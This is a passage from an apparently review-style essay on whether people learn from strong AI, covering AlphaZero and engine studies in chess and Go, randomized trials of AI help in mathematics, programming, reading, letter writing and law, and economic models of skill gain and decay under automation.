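| 2 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| All four | 52 | 13 | 24 |

One of the plans involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move and then retreated, because the advanced pawn would become a weakness later. The grandmaster who studied this plan solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterwards.

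All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth did so by only one puzzle. The study had no control group, so the second set of puzzles may simply have been easier, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters remembered the plans a month later. Still, the study makes it plausible that the best humans can learn some of a superhuman program's knowledge if researchers do a lot of work to select and present it.

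Most people get no such help. A chess engine gives them a number for who is ahead and a line of best moves for both sides. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, calculated how hard such lines are to follow. The engine calculates its number as if both players will always find the best move. Most people will see the best move when it is much better than the second-best, but only a strong player will see it when the two are close.

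Barthelemy's formula for the chance of choosing the better of two moves is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is the difference in value between the moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice. He set Δ₀ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. With these values, when the moves differ by half a pawn (Δ = 50), the expert chooses the better one 99 per cent of the time and the beginner 62 per cent. If an engine's line contains eight such choices in a row, counting both sides' moves, the expert chooses correctly every time in about 95 per cent of attempts and the beginner in about 2 per cent.

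Barthelemy applied the method to some 9,500 positions from a 2023 world championship in rapid chess. The results suggest that most engine lines are too complex for anyone but experts, and that experts struggle too when the position is nearly level. In about 64 per cent of the positions, neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn. Barthelemy assumed the skill levels used in these calculations and did not test any players. A player can still learn from a line they would never have found, by playing through it slowly and asking why each alternative fails.

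The best move for a perfect player is evidently not always the best advice for someone who has to play on alone. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 people played 600 games from chosen positions. Some games began after the strongest engine's recommended move, and others began after a move chosen because players of the participant's strength usually do well after it. Players rated under 2,000 won significantly more often after the second kind of move, while for stronger players there was no difference. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a large effect, and in simulations on random positions the advantage was at most a few percentage points. They measured assisted performance and did not test whether anyone learned.

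### Why games are a favourable case

Go tournaments forbid players from using AI during a game, so professionals can benefit from it only by learning from it beforehand. In most jobs, a person with an excellent AI system can let it do the work, so games are more like programming contests than like work in a hospital or an office. The ban makes it much more likely that people will do the thinking through which they learn, which is the premise of the co-improvement thesis most in doubt in other settings.

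Go and chess also give players unusually good feedback. A game ends within hours with a clear result, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out. After the game, a program can show the player which move lowered the chance of winning, and by how much. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, has described a fall from 60 to 40 per cent as an error and a fall from 80 to 20 as a critical mistake. He said that players used to replay their games together and argue about where they had gone wrong, but that this practice has become "almost meaningless" since the programs arrived.

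Go and chess players also have good reason to improve their own skill, because professionals earn prize money for playing well themselves and amateurs usually enjoy getting better. Hardly anyone plays because they need the finished game. An office worker who needs a report by five o'clock has much less reason to care whether writing it improves their skill.

The results from Go and chess show that people can learn from a machine that is much better than they are. But these results provide little evidence about how often people will do so when they could hand the task to the machine instead.

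### What became of human and computer chess teams

For a while, people hoped that humans and chess engines would play best together. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue the year before, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines.

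At the time, engines still had weaknesses that a careful human could find, for example by running several engines and examining the positions where they disagreed. As engines got stronger, humans had less to correct. Suppose an engine picks the best move in 95 positions out of 100. Its human partner fixes two of the five errors but also wrongly overrules three good moves. The team then gets 94 right, one fewer than the engine alone. Even an expert can improve on a very strong engine only by overruling it rarely and almost always correctly.

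Human input now adds almost nothing to a top engine's play. Correspondence chess gives players days for each move and officially allows engines, and almost every game at the highest level ends in a draw. The human players evidently cannot add enough to beat each other. Outside games, people may continue to improve on what AI does alone for longer, since they often know things about their work situation that the AI does not.

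Bilalić and colleagues found that the best human players' moves became more accurate over the same decades in which engines caught up with and then overtook them. At the time of the study, Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851 and the engine Stockfish over 3550. By the usual formula, a 700-point gap means that Carlsen could expect about 2 points from 100 games. The exact figure is uncertain because engines and humans earn their ratings against different opponents, but the engine is clearly stronger.

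Ratings can also hide human progress because they measure players relative to one another. If everyone improves equally, no rating changes. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, estimate that a given classical chess rating since Covid corresponds to a higher pre-Covid rating, especially among weaker players.

Human skill can rise while the gap to the machine widens, because the machine improves faster. The gap does no harm to a chess player who only wants to get better, but it would matter to someone whose job was to check the engine's moves. In 1990, a grandmaster could still point out where the best chess computer had gone wrong. Today's grandmasters play more accurately than those of 1990 but are less able to find the best engine's mistakes.

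## Learning with AI help: experiments that then take the AI away

Outside Go and chess tournaments, people can usually let the AI do the work, so what they learn depends on whether they keep thinking anyway. Several teams have tested this with randomised trials that end in a test taken without AI. On that test, AI users did worse than the control group in mathematics, programming and reading, better in letter writing, and at least as well in law.

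### Losses in mathematics, programming and reading

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, in grades 9 to 11. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, students reviewed a topic they had already studied. They solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help.

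One group had only the notes and textbook during practice. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat tool similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The second group scored 48 per cent higher than the first on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower on the exam. Bastani and colleagues analysed the students' conversations with GPT Base and found that they often asked for solutions and copied them. The students did not think they had learned any less.

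A third group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions, written with input from teachers, to give hints instead of solutions. These students scored 127 per cent higher on the practice problems than the group without AI, and about the same on the exam. So GPT Tutor prevented the loss but did not produce a gain, despite the much higher practice scores. The teachers' input may also have improved the help in other ways, so we can't tell from this trial how much withholding answers contributed. Each exam directly followed the practice, so we also don't know what any of the groups remembered at the end of term.

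Experienced programmers had similar trouble with new material. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Nearly all had been coding for at least four years, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Then, without AI, everyone took a 14-question quiz on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

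The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the group without AI, out of a possible 27. Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 17 per cent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, but all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

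The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Screen recordings suggest this was because programmers without AI had more practice fixing errors: they ran into a median of three, compared with one for AI users. Some errors were only typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting a function without telling the program to wait for its result. Fixing those required learning ideas that the quiz tested. The gap in debugging also matters for oversight, because people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its bugs.

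The trial's main weakness is its setting. The programmers earned a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible, and had no reason to care about Trio after that hour. Someone who needed the library for their job might have asked the assistant different questions.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested more basic skills on many more people, with 1,222 participants across three online experiments. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could also skip problems. Wrong answers had no penalty, so the researchers took skipping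 as a sign that someone had given up.

The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. These are the results on the final three problems, which nobody could use AI for:

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
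| Fractions, first version | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but AI users could solve three by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

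The second version excluded people based on a short test before the practice, and the difference in problems solved shrank to 0.19 standard deviations. The loss of about 0.42 in Fan's survey matches the first and third experiments, but the second experiment was the largest of the three.

The evidence on giving up is less consistent. In the second version, chance alone would produce a skipping gap that large about one time in four. The gap is clearer in the reading experiment, which had about 85 people in each group.

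People do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the lower scores probably reflect missed practice or less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. But participants earned the same whatever they answered, and they might have tried harder if their pay had depended on it. Some people in either group may also have cheated. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

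### Gains in letter writing and law

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with cover letters. The researchers taught 2,238 online participants five principles of professional writing, such as making a text easy to read and using only the formatting it needs. One group then practised by improving a badly written letter on their own, another practised with an AI tool that rewrote the letter according to the principles, and a third did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI.

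The people who had practised with AI wrote letters that were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who had practised alone, although they had typed about a quarter as much during practice. The next day, 87 per cent of participants came back for another test, and the difference was 0.41 standard deviations.

Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, and 65 per cent wrongly predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI. In a survey of 2,637 young American adults, 62 per cent agreed that AI makes people learn less.

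Another experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with 49 professional editors who had 25 years' experience on average. Participants wrote a letter and revised it the next day with the AI tool, with an editor's comments and corrections, or with examples and tips they found on Google. On a later unaided test, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editors' group and 0.46 higher than the Google group. But when other people compared pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview, the AI group and the editors' group did equally well.

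These human readers' choices matter because GPT-4o produced the main scores, and it marked the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so anyone who saw the tool's version had seen what the scoring rewarded. The human readers also favoured the group that practised with AI over the group that practised alone, but by less than the scores might suggest. They chose the AI group's letters 54 per cent of the time and the solo group's 50 per cent.

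A final experiment helps explain the gain. Some participants did not practise and only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten. They improved as much as the people who practised with the tool, and the benefit was still there a day later. This complicates the premise that people learn from AI only if they do the thinking themselves. These participants presumably still had to notice what made the letter better and apply it to a new one, but they could do that by reading an example.

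In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) at the University of Minnesota expected AI to harm law students' understanding but found no sign that it did. They gave about 100 second- and third-year students a problem about restrictions on the use of personal property. The students first wrote a memo summarising the law from five sources, half of them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half without AI. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Finally, they wrote a second memo without AI, applying the law to a client's case.

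First memos written with AI were 50 to 70 per cent better than those written without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The AI group did no worse on the multiple-choice questions and wrote better second memos.

However, the second memo was not a fully unaided test. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group was working from a better summary. Daniel Schwarcz, a co-author of the study, says in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the AI group's advantage disappears when the analysis controls for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped the students understand the law. But the same pattern would also appear if they had copied good points from a good summary. The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and on those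 the researchers report only that AI did no harm.

Time pressure may also have favoured the AI group. In Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader objected that students had only 75 minutes to read the sources and write the first memo. A co-author replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, and that students without AI took about 69 minutes on average. The AI group took about 61. But an average of 69 minutes is close enough to the limit that many students without AI may have run out of time.

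The researchers told the students to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The trial therefore shows that careful use need not harm understanding in the short run, but it doesn't show that people will be careful without such instructions.

In the last part of the trial, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with AI. The weaker memos improved, but the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students in a hurry accepted changes that made their writing less precise. However, no group revised without AI, and very high or low scores tend to move towards the average on a second marking, so AI may not explain all of the change. Schwarcz still bans AI in his first-year classes because nobody has data on its long-term effects on legal skills.

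### Why the results differ

The people without AI learned much more in some trials than in others. Shen and Tamkin's programmers got an error message when their code failed, and Liu and colleagues' control groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a fraction problem wrong. So they could learn from practising alone, while people who copied answers from the AI missed much of that practice. In the letter-writing experiment, people who practised alone got only one suggestion for improvement. A day later they did no better than people who had not practised at all, so the AI did not have to teach very well to help more than practising alone.

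The tasks also differ in how much people can learn from a finished answer. Reading a good cover letter shows people what a good one looks like. The answer to 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2, but nobody can learn from "1/2" how to find a common denominator. Lira and colleagues make the same point about mathematics and programming, and doubt their result would apply to either.

Even on the same task, people used the AI in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

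| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
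| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI as a complement scored higher than those who used it as a substitute. Those who asked only about concepts needed only two and a half minutes more than those who had the AI write everything, and they scored 26 percentage points higher. More effort was not enough by itself, since some programmers spent longer typing out the AI's code by hand but scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

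### What researchers assigned and what people chose

The six groups of programmers are tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions about concepts may have understood this kind of programming better from the start.

Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The people with access to AI reported afterwards how they had used it. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and the 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent. The 12 per cent who said they had not used the AI solved 89 per cent.

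The control group solved only 77 per cent, although its members had also practised without AI, so the AI can hardly have caused that difference. More likely, people who turn down offered answers are more able or more motivated than average, even though the groups scored about equally on the easy problems at the start. Likewise, those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with.

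The logic-puzzle studies combine both kinds of evidence. In the August 2026 study described earlier, the researchers randomly assigned the price of AI help, but people chose how long to think before asking for it. When everyone later worked without AI, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had had expensive help and 92 for those who had had none. Because the price was random, this is better evidence that easy access to help slowed their learning.

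*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment with similar puzzles. The researchers matched each of 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles, with someone who had never asked but had been about as fast and accurate at the start. On the final unaided puzzles, the heavy users placed 4.15 of six objects correctly and took 116 seconds, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Light users did about as well as their matches.

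Matching people on their starting scores makes ability a less likely explanation for the difference, but it doesn't rule out patience or interest. Someone who finds the puzzles boring may both ask for more help and try less hard at the end.

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to tools that encourage different kinds of use, as Bastani and colleagues did in the mathematics trial. Students assigned GPT Tutor asked for help or attempted an answer themselves more often than students assigned GPT Base, and they avoided the loss that GPT Base caused. This is the best evidence in these trials that how people use AI affects what they learn.

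When people could choose how to use AI, many did not use it in a way that helped them learn. Most of Liu and colleagues' AI users used it mainly to get answers, and half of the programmers whom Shen and Tamkin classified used it in ways associated with low scores. People might change their habits if they noticed they were learning less. Bastani and colleagues' students did not notice, but Shen and Tamkin's AI users rated their own learning lower than the group without AI did, and some said they had been lazy.

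So the premise that people will do the thinking they learn from looks doubtful when they can get answers without effort, at least in short tasks where little depends on what they learn. It looks more plausible when a tool or teacher steers them towards that thinking.

### Would a better AI teach more?

None of the trials so far compares a weaker AI model with a stronger one. Between them they used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on different tasks and with different people, so comparing their results would reveal little about the models.

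The May 2026 logic-puzzle experiment comes closest to testing the co-improvement thesis. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 132 people to one of three groups. One group had no help. People in the other two could ask a simulated AI for help once per puzzle, which revealed the correct position of one object in the second group and three in the third. The AI was always right, so the two kinds of help differed only in how much they revealed.

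The more informative help seemed to raise performance while people had it. On the final unaided puzzles, people who had received it did about as well as people who had never had help. People who had received the less informative help did somewhat worse, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 times in 100. Wu and colleagues suspect that the less informative help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzles much easier, since it sometimes only repeated a clue they already had. People still asked for it on about a fifth of the puzzles.

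The better helper may therefore have done less harm than the worse one, but people did not learn more with it than without any helper.

The average may also hide a difference between stronger and weaker solvers. Among people who had worked without AI, those who had started in the better half later placed 4.82 objects correctly per minute, and those who had started in the weaker half placed 3.36. Among people who had received the more informative help, the figures were 5.19 and 2.63. The weaker solvers had asked for help on 37 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 22 per cent for the stronger ones, and had spent less of their time thinking alone. Yet they were slightly more confident that they had found a strategy. If this pattern holds up, better AI could widen the gap between strong and weak learners. But each of the four averages comes from only about 20 people.

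Revealing three positions instead of one is also a limited kind of improvement. Unlike the puzzle helper, a more capable AI could explain a method or work out what a learner has misunderstood.

Other research gives little sign that students learn more with newer models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used the more capable ChatGPT-4. The paper suggests this may be because coursework seldom needed more than the older model could do. But the studies also differed in other ways, which could hide a real effect of the model.

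Older AI could already teach some mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT-written hints and by 1.85 per cent with no help. Another experiment varied AI quality directly by giving recruiters better or worse AI, but it tested how they handled the advice, not what they learned from it.

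If an AI can already supply everything a learner needs to know, greater capability may mainly make it easier for the learner to avoid thinking. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and they had to understand something about the task to know what to ask. With a coding agent, they could hand over the whole job in one sentence. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less that way, although there might be more to learn from the agent's code.

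## Models of skill that grows with practice and decays without it

None of those trials lasted long enough to show how skilled people are after years of work with AI. Economists and management researchers have approached the question with mathematical models, which work out what would follow from assumptions about practice, forgetting and incentives. These models can show how better AI could raise skill in one job and lower it in another, and which facts would determine the outcome, but they can't show that either effect actually occurs.

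### A worked illustration

Let s be a person's unaided skill, measured as an average score from 0 to 1. Let h be the share of the work she does herself, while an AI does the rest. In each period of, say, a few months, her skill changes by

0.2h(0.7 − s) − 0.1(1 − h)s

The first part is learning, which is faster when she does more of the work and when her skill is further below 0.7, the highest level she can reach through practice alone. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as she hands over more of the work. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real job.

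Her skill stops changing when learning and forgetting cancel out, so that 0.2h(0.7 − s) = 0.1(1 − h)s. Solving for s gives her long-run skill, 1.4h/(1 + h):

| Share of the work she does | Long-run skill |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0 |

She loses a third of her skill if she hands over half of the work, and all of her skill if she hands over all of the work.

How much work a person should hand to an AI depends on the AI's *capability*, which is how good its output is when it works, and its *reliability*, which is how often it works. Suppose the AI scores 0.8 when it works and zero when it fails. If it fails on a share p of the tasks, its average score is 0.8(1 − p), which beats a fully practised person's 0.7 whenever p is below 12.5 per cent. An employer who cares only about output would then hand every task to the AI, and the person's skill would fall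 to zero without practice. If the AI's score when it works rises to 0.95, the threshold rises to about 26 per cent, so a more capable AI can be worth using even if it fails more often.

This calculation leaves out her ability to step in when the AI fails. Suppose the AI fails on 10 per cent of tasks, so obviously that she always notices, and scores 0.8 on the rest. At first she redoes the failed tasks with a skill of 0.70, and the average across all tasks is 0.79. But she now does only a tenth of the work, so her skill falls to 0.13 and the average to 0.73. The whole drop comes from the tasks where the AI fails, on which her score has fallen from 0.70 to 0.13. An employer who watched only the average would see a drop of 0.06 and might not worry much.

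In the model so far, better AI can only lower her skill, because it affects only how much work she hands over. According to the co-improvement thesis, it also teaches her. Suppose she learns things from the AI that she could never have learned from practice alone, and the ceiling on her skill rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Her long-run skill is then 1.8h/(1 + h). If she still does at least 64 per cent of the work, her skill ends up above 0.7, the most she could have reached without AI. If she does half, it ends up at 0.60, below that level.

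In this model, the effect of better AI depends on how much it adds to what a person can learn and how much practice it takes away. AI gave Go professionals more to learn without reducing their practice, since they still had to play every tournament move themselves. Most published models include only the loss of practice.

### How more help can lower output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (May 2026) models a worker who chooses how hard to work and who is better at checking AI output when she has more skill. Her output depends on the sum of her effort and a contribution that her skill and the AI make together. Each increase in that sum adds no more output than the one before, and usually less, so at some point more effort isn't worthwhile. With a better AI, she reaches that point with less effort. If her skill never changed, this would do no harm, because she would produce at least as much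 as before while working less hard.

But in the full model, skill changes. Effort moves workers up through a series of skill levels, while forgetting moves them down at a constant rate. More help from the AI reduces effort, so in the long run more workers are at the lower levels. Total output can then fall even though the AI doesn't lower anyone's output at any given skill level.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 workers are skilled and produce 10 units each, and the other 50 are unskilled and produce 6, so the average is 8. A better AI raises the skilled workers' output to 11. The unskilled workers use it to save effort and still produce 6. Because they practise less, fewer of them become skilled, and eventually only 30 of the 100 workers are skilled. The average is then 7.5.

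When the model has two skill levels, output can rise, then fall, then rise again as the AI improves. The second rise begins when the AI is so good that nobody makes any effort. Skill can't fall further at that point, so every improvement in the AI raises output. Two studies of the same job could therefore reach opposite conclusions about better AI if one took place during the fall and the other after it.

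The fall occurs only if learning depends strongly on effort and skills fade quickly. If skills hardly fade, nearly everyone eventually reaches the top level, with or without much help. The paper therefore predicts the paradox mainly for new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, and seldom for basic ones. The main version assumes workers think only about the present, but the paper reports that the paradox can also arise when they plan ahead.

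The paper also describes how a more reliable AI can lead to fewer finished tasks, even when workers forget nothing. Suppose a worker gains 1 from a finished task and loses 0.3 from the effort of doing it. An AI can do the whole task, but she has to decide whether to do it herself before she knows if the AI has succeeded. If the AI works 60 per cent of the time, her effort is needed 40 per cent of the time, so it gains her 0.4 on average. That is more than the 0.3 she loses, so she does the task and it always gets done. If the AI works 80 per cent of the time, her effort gains her only 0.2 on average, so she relies on the AI and a fifth of the tasks fail.

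The more reliable AI has lowered output from 1 to 0.8. The worker is better off, because she used to get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and now gets 0.8 for no effort, but anyone who depends on her work may be worse off. The paradox disappears if she can see how good the AI's answer is before she decides what to do.

When the paper's model includes both forgetting and unreliable AI, the workforce can split into two groups. Skilled workers can tell when the AI has failed, so they know when their effort is worthwhile, and they get practice by fixing the failures. Unskilled workers can't tell, so they may rely on the AI every time and get no practice.

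### A far-sighted choice that ends in lower skill

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows why people might use AI even if they know it will reduce their skill. Its equation for skill has the same form as the one in the illustration, except that learning and forgetting happen at the same rate, so a worker who uses AI for 20 per cent of her work ends up with 80 per cent of the skill she could have had.

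Caosun and Aral divide the benefit of an AI tool into two parts. One part is the same for every user, and it makes up most of the benefit in a job like data entry. The other part grows with the user's skill. For example, a diagnostic system that lists several possible illnesses is worth more to a doctor who can judge between them.

A decision-maker then chooses how much to use the tool, knowing exactly how fast skill will fade. Suppose a fully practised worker produces 1 unit of output, and AI adds about 0.8 to whatever she would have produced on the tasks where she uses it. With Caosun and Aral's baseline values for everything else, the best choice is to use AI for about 17 per cent of the work. Output immediately rises from 1 to 1.13, then declines with her skill, falling below 1 after about five years and settling at 0.96.

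The choice is still rational for a decision-maker who cares somewhat more about this year than next year, because the early gains outweigh the later losses, which are small each year but never end. Caosun and Aral conclude that warning people about skill loss won't prevent it, since the decision-maker in the model already knows about it.

Caosun and Aral call this outcome *steady-state loss*. In a worse outcome, the *augmentation trap*, the worker would have been better off over her whole career without the AI. She can't end up there by her own choice in this model, since she could always have refused the tool. But a manager can put her there, because the manager can get the early gains and leave before the skill is lost. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26 per cent, while a worker planning for ten years would choose 14 per cent. Her skill ends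 up at 0.75 of its potential under the manager's choice and 0.86 under her own.

AI can also widen the skill gap between beginners and experts. If it adds a lot to a beginner's work and little to an expert's, beginners use it most and lose the practice they need, while experts use it less and keep improving. In another example, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill end up with none, while those who start with more than a third reach their full potential. Caosun and Aral expect this divergence mostly in occupations where expertise takes many years to build.

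All of these results depend on the assumption that using AI always reduces a worker's skill on balance. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this and add that their conclusions don't apply where AI helps people learn. Their model therefore isn't evidence against the premise that a better system gives people more to learn from, because it excludes that possibility by assumption.

Two later papers change other assumptions. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI gets her skill back, and it takes about 2.3 years to recover half of what she lost. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes instead that the less skill is left, the harder it is to rebuild, for example because the mentors and routines that supported it have gone. This creates a tipping point below which skill keeps falling even after people return to their old way of working, and only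 deliberate retraining brings it back. With the values in Battu's main example, the tipping point is at about 5 per cent of maximum skill, so people would have to lose nearly all their skill to reach it. If the AI encourages people to explore more, for instance by suggesting rival explanations, skill rises instead.

The other paper, *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), models a firm with junior and senior staff in which the AI improves over time. In the model, AI first takes over work that people have written down, which is mostly junior work. As it learns to do more, the firm can replace seniors with cheaper juniors who use AI. In the main scenario, the junior share of staff rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035. But juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks the AI doesn't yet cover, and fewer of those remain each year. The timing depends heavily on how fast AI picks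 up experts' unwritten judgement, which Catrinescu acknowledges nobody has measured.

### Whom a firm keeps in practice

In the illustration, the AI's capability and reliability both affect how much work a person hands over. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines how each affects an employer's decision about how much practice to give a worker. In the paper's model, the worker performs worse than the AI when the AI works, and takes over when it fails. The firm decides how much to involve her while the AI is working. Involving her lowers output now but maintains the skill she will need later.

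The firm loses more from this practice as AI improves. When a trainee with a skill of 0.3 does a task that an AI would have done at 0.8, the firm loses 0.5. With an AI that scores 0.95, it loses 0.65. The loss also grows as the AI becomes more reliable, because the AI would have done better than the trainee on more occasions.

She also needs more deliberate practice as the AI gets more reliable, because she gets less of it from failures. Singh and colleagues derive a formula for how involved she has to be just to keep her skill where it is. With the rates of learning and forgetting from their own numerical examples, it gives these results:

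| How often the AI fails | Involvement needed to keep her skill |
|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

If the AI were nearly perfect, she would have to stay involved in almost everything to be ready for its very rare failures.

Singh and colleagues first consider a firm whose worker can't leave for another employer. The firm values her skill only for when the AI fails, so it gives her less practice if it expects the AI to become more reliable. How well it expects the AI to perform when it works doesn't affect how much practice she gets, because she isn't needed then. The firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and it can bring them up to a useful level while still paying them relatively low wages.

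If workers can change jobs, the pattern can reverse. Singh and colleagues assume that two firms pay the same market wage and compete by offering work that builds skill. Such work appeals most to workers just below the AI's level, because pay rises steeply at the top of the range. The firm also loses little by involving them, since they are nearly as good as the AI. Firms may then give most of the practice to people who are already skilled.

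In this version, greater capability leads firms to offer more practice, because workers can learn more from a better AI and are more eager to join a firm that lets them learn from it. This is the clearest case in these models of better AI raising skill. Greater reliability can either increase or reduce practice. In one numerical example, firms offer the most practice when the AI fails about half the time. Few firms would buy an AI that unreliable, so improving the reliability of the AI they actually use would probably reduce practice.

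That result depends on Singh and colleagues' assumption that workers learn both by working with a functioning AI and by covering for it when it fails. Under this assumption, they learn most when the AI sometimes works and sometimes fails. When workers in the model learn in only one of these ways, the peak at medium reliability weakens or disappears. The assumption of equal pay seems to matter less, because the main results held in a numerical check that allowed firms to offer bonuses.

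### Who pays for the practice

Singh and colleagues are partly answering the economist Gary Becker, who asked in 1962 who pays for *general training*, which is useful to any employer. Suppose it raises a worker's output from 100 to 120 a day. Any rival firm would now pay her 120, so her employer must pay 120 too and gets no return on the training. Becker concluded that in a competitive market the worker pays for such training herself, by accepting a lower wage while she learns, and earns a higher wage afterwards.

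Later research found exceptions to Becker's reasoning. Singh and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), who showed that firms may pay for general training when it raises wages less than output. If training adds 20 to a worker's output but only 10 to her wage, the employer keeps the other 10. In Singh and colleagues' own model, Becker's reasoning holds if workers give little attention to how much a job will teach them. If they give it a lot of attention, a firm may offer more practice than it would to workers who couldn't leave.

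If Becker's model holds in a profession, trainees will have to pay for their practice, and AI makes that practice more expensive. In the past, a trainee's work was worth something to the firm even while she was learning. If an AI can do the same work better and almost for free, the firm gives up more by letting her do it, so she would have to accept a larger pay cut. Many trainees presumably couldn't afford that. Unless somebody else pays, some skills might then disappear even though everyone involved would like to keep them.

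### Which part of the job the machine takes

These models treat a job as a single kind of work, but most jobs combine hard tasks with easy ones. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automating the easy tasks makes the remaining job harder, so fewer people can do it and pay rises, whereas automating the hard tasks lets more people do the job, so pay falls.

They tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. To find which tasks had disappeared, they compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday language and typical of a particular field.

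Computers took over a lot of routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the work that remained was different. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stocking after losing tasks such as checking goods against specifications and working out prices.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
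|---|---|---|---|---|
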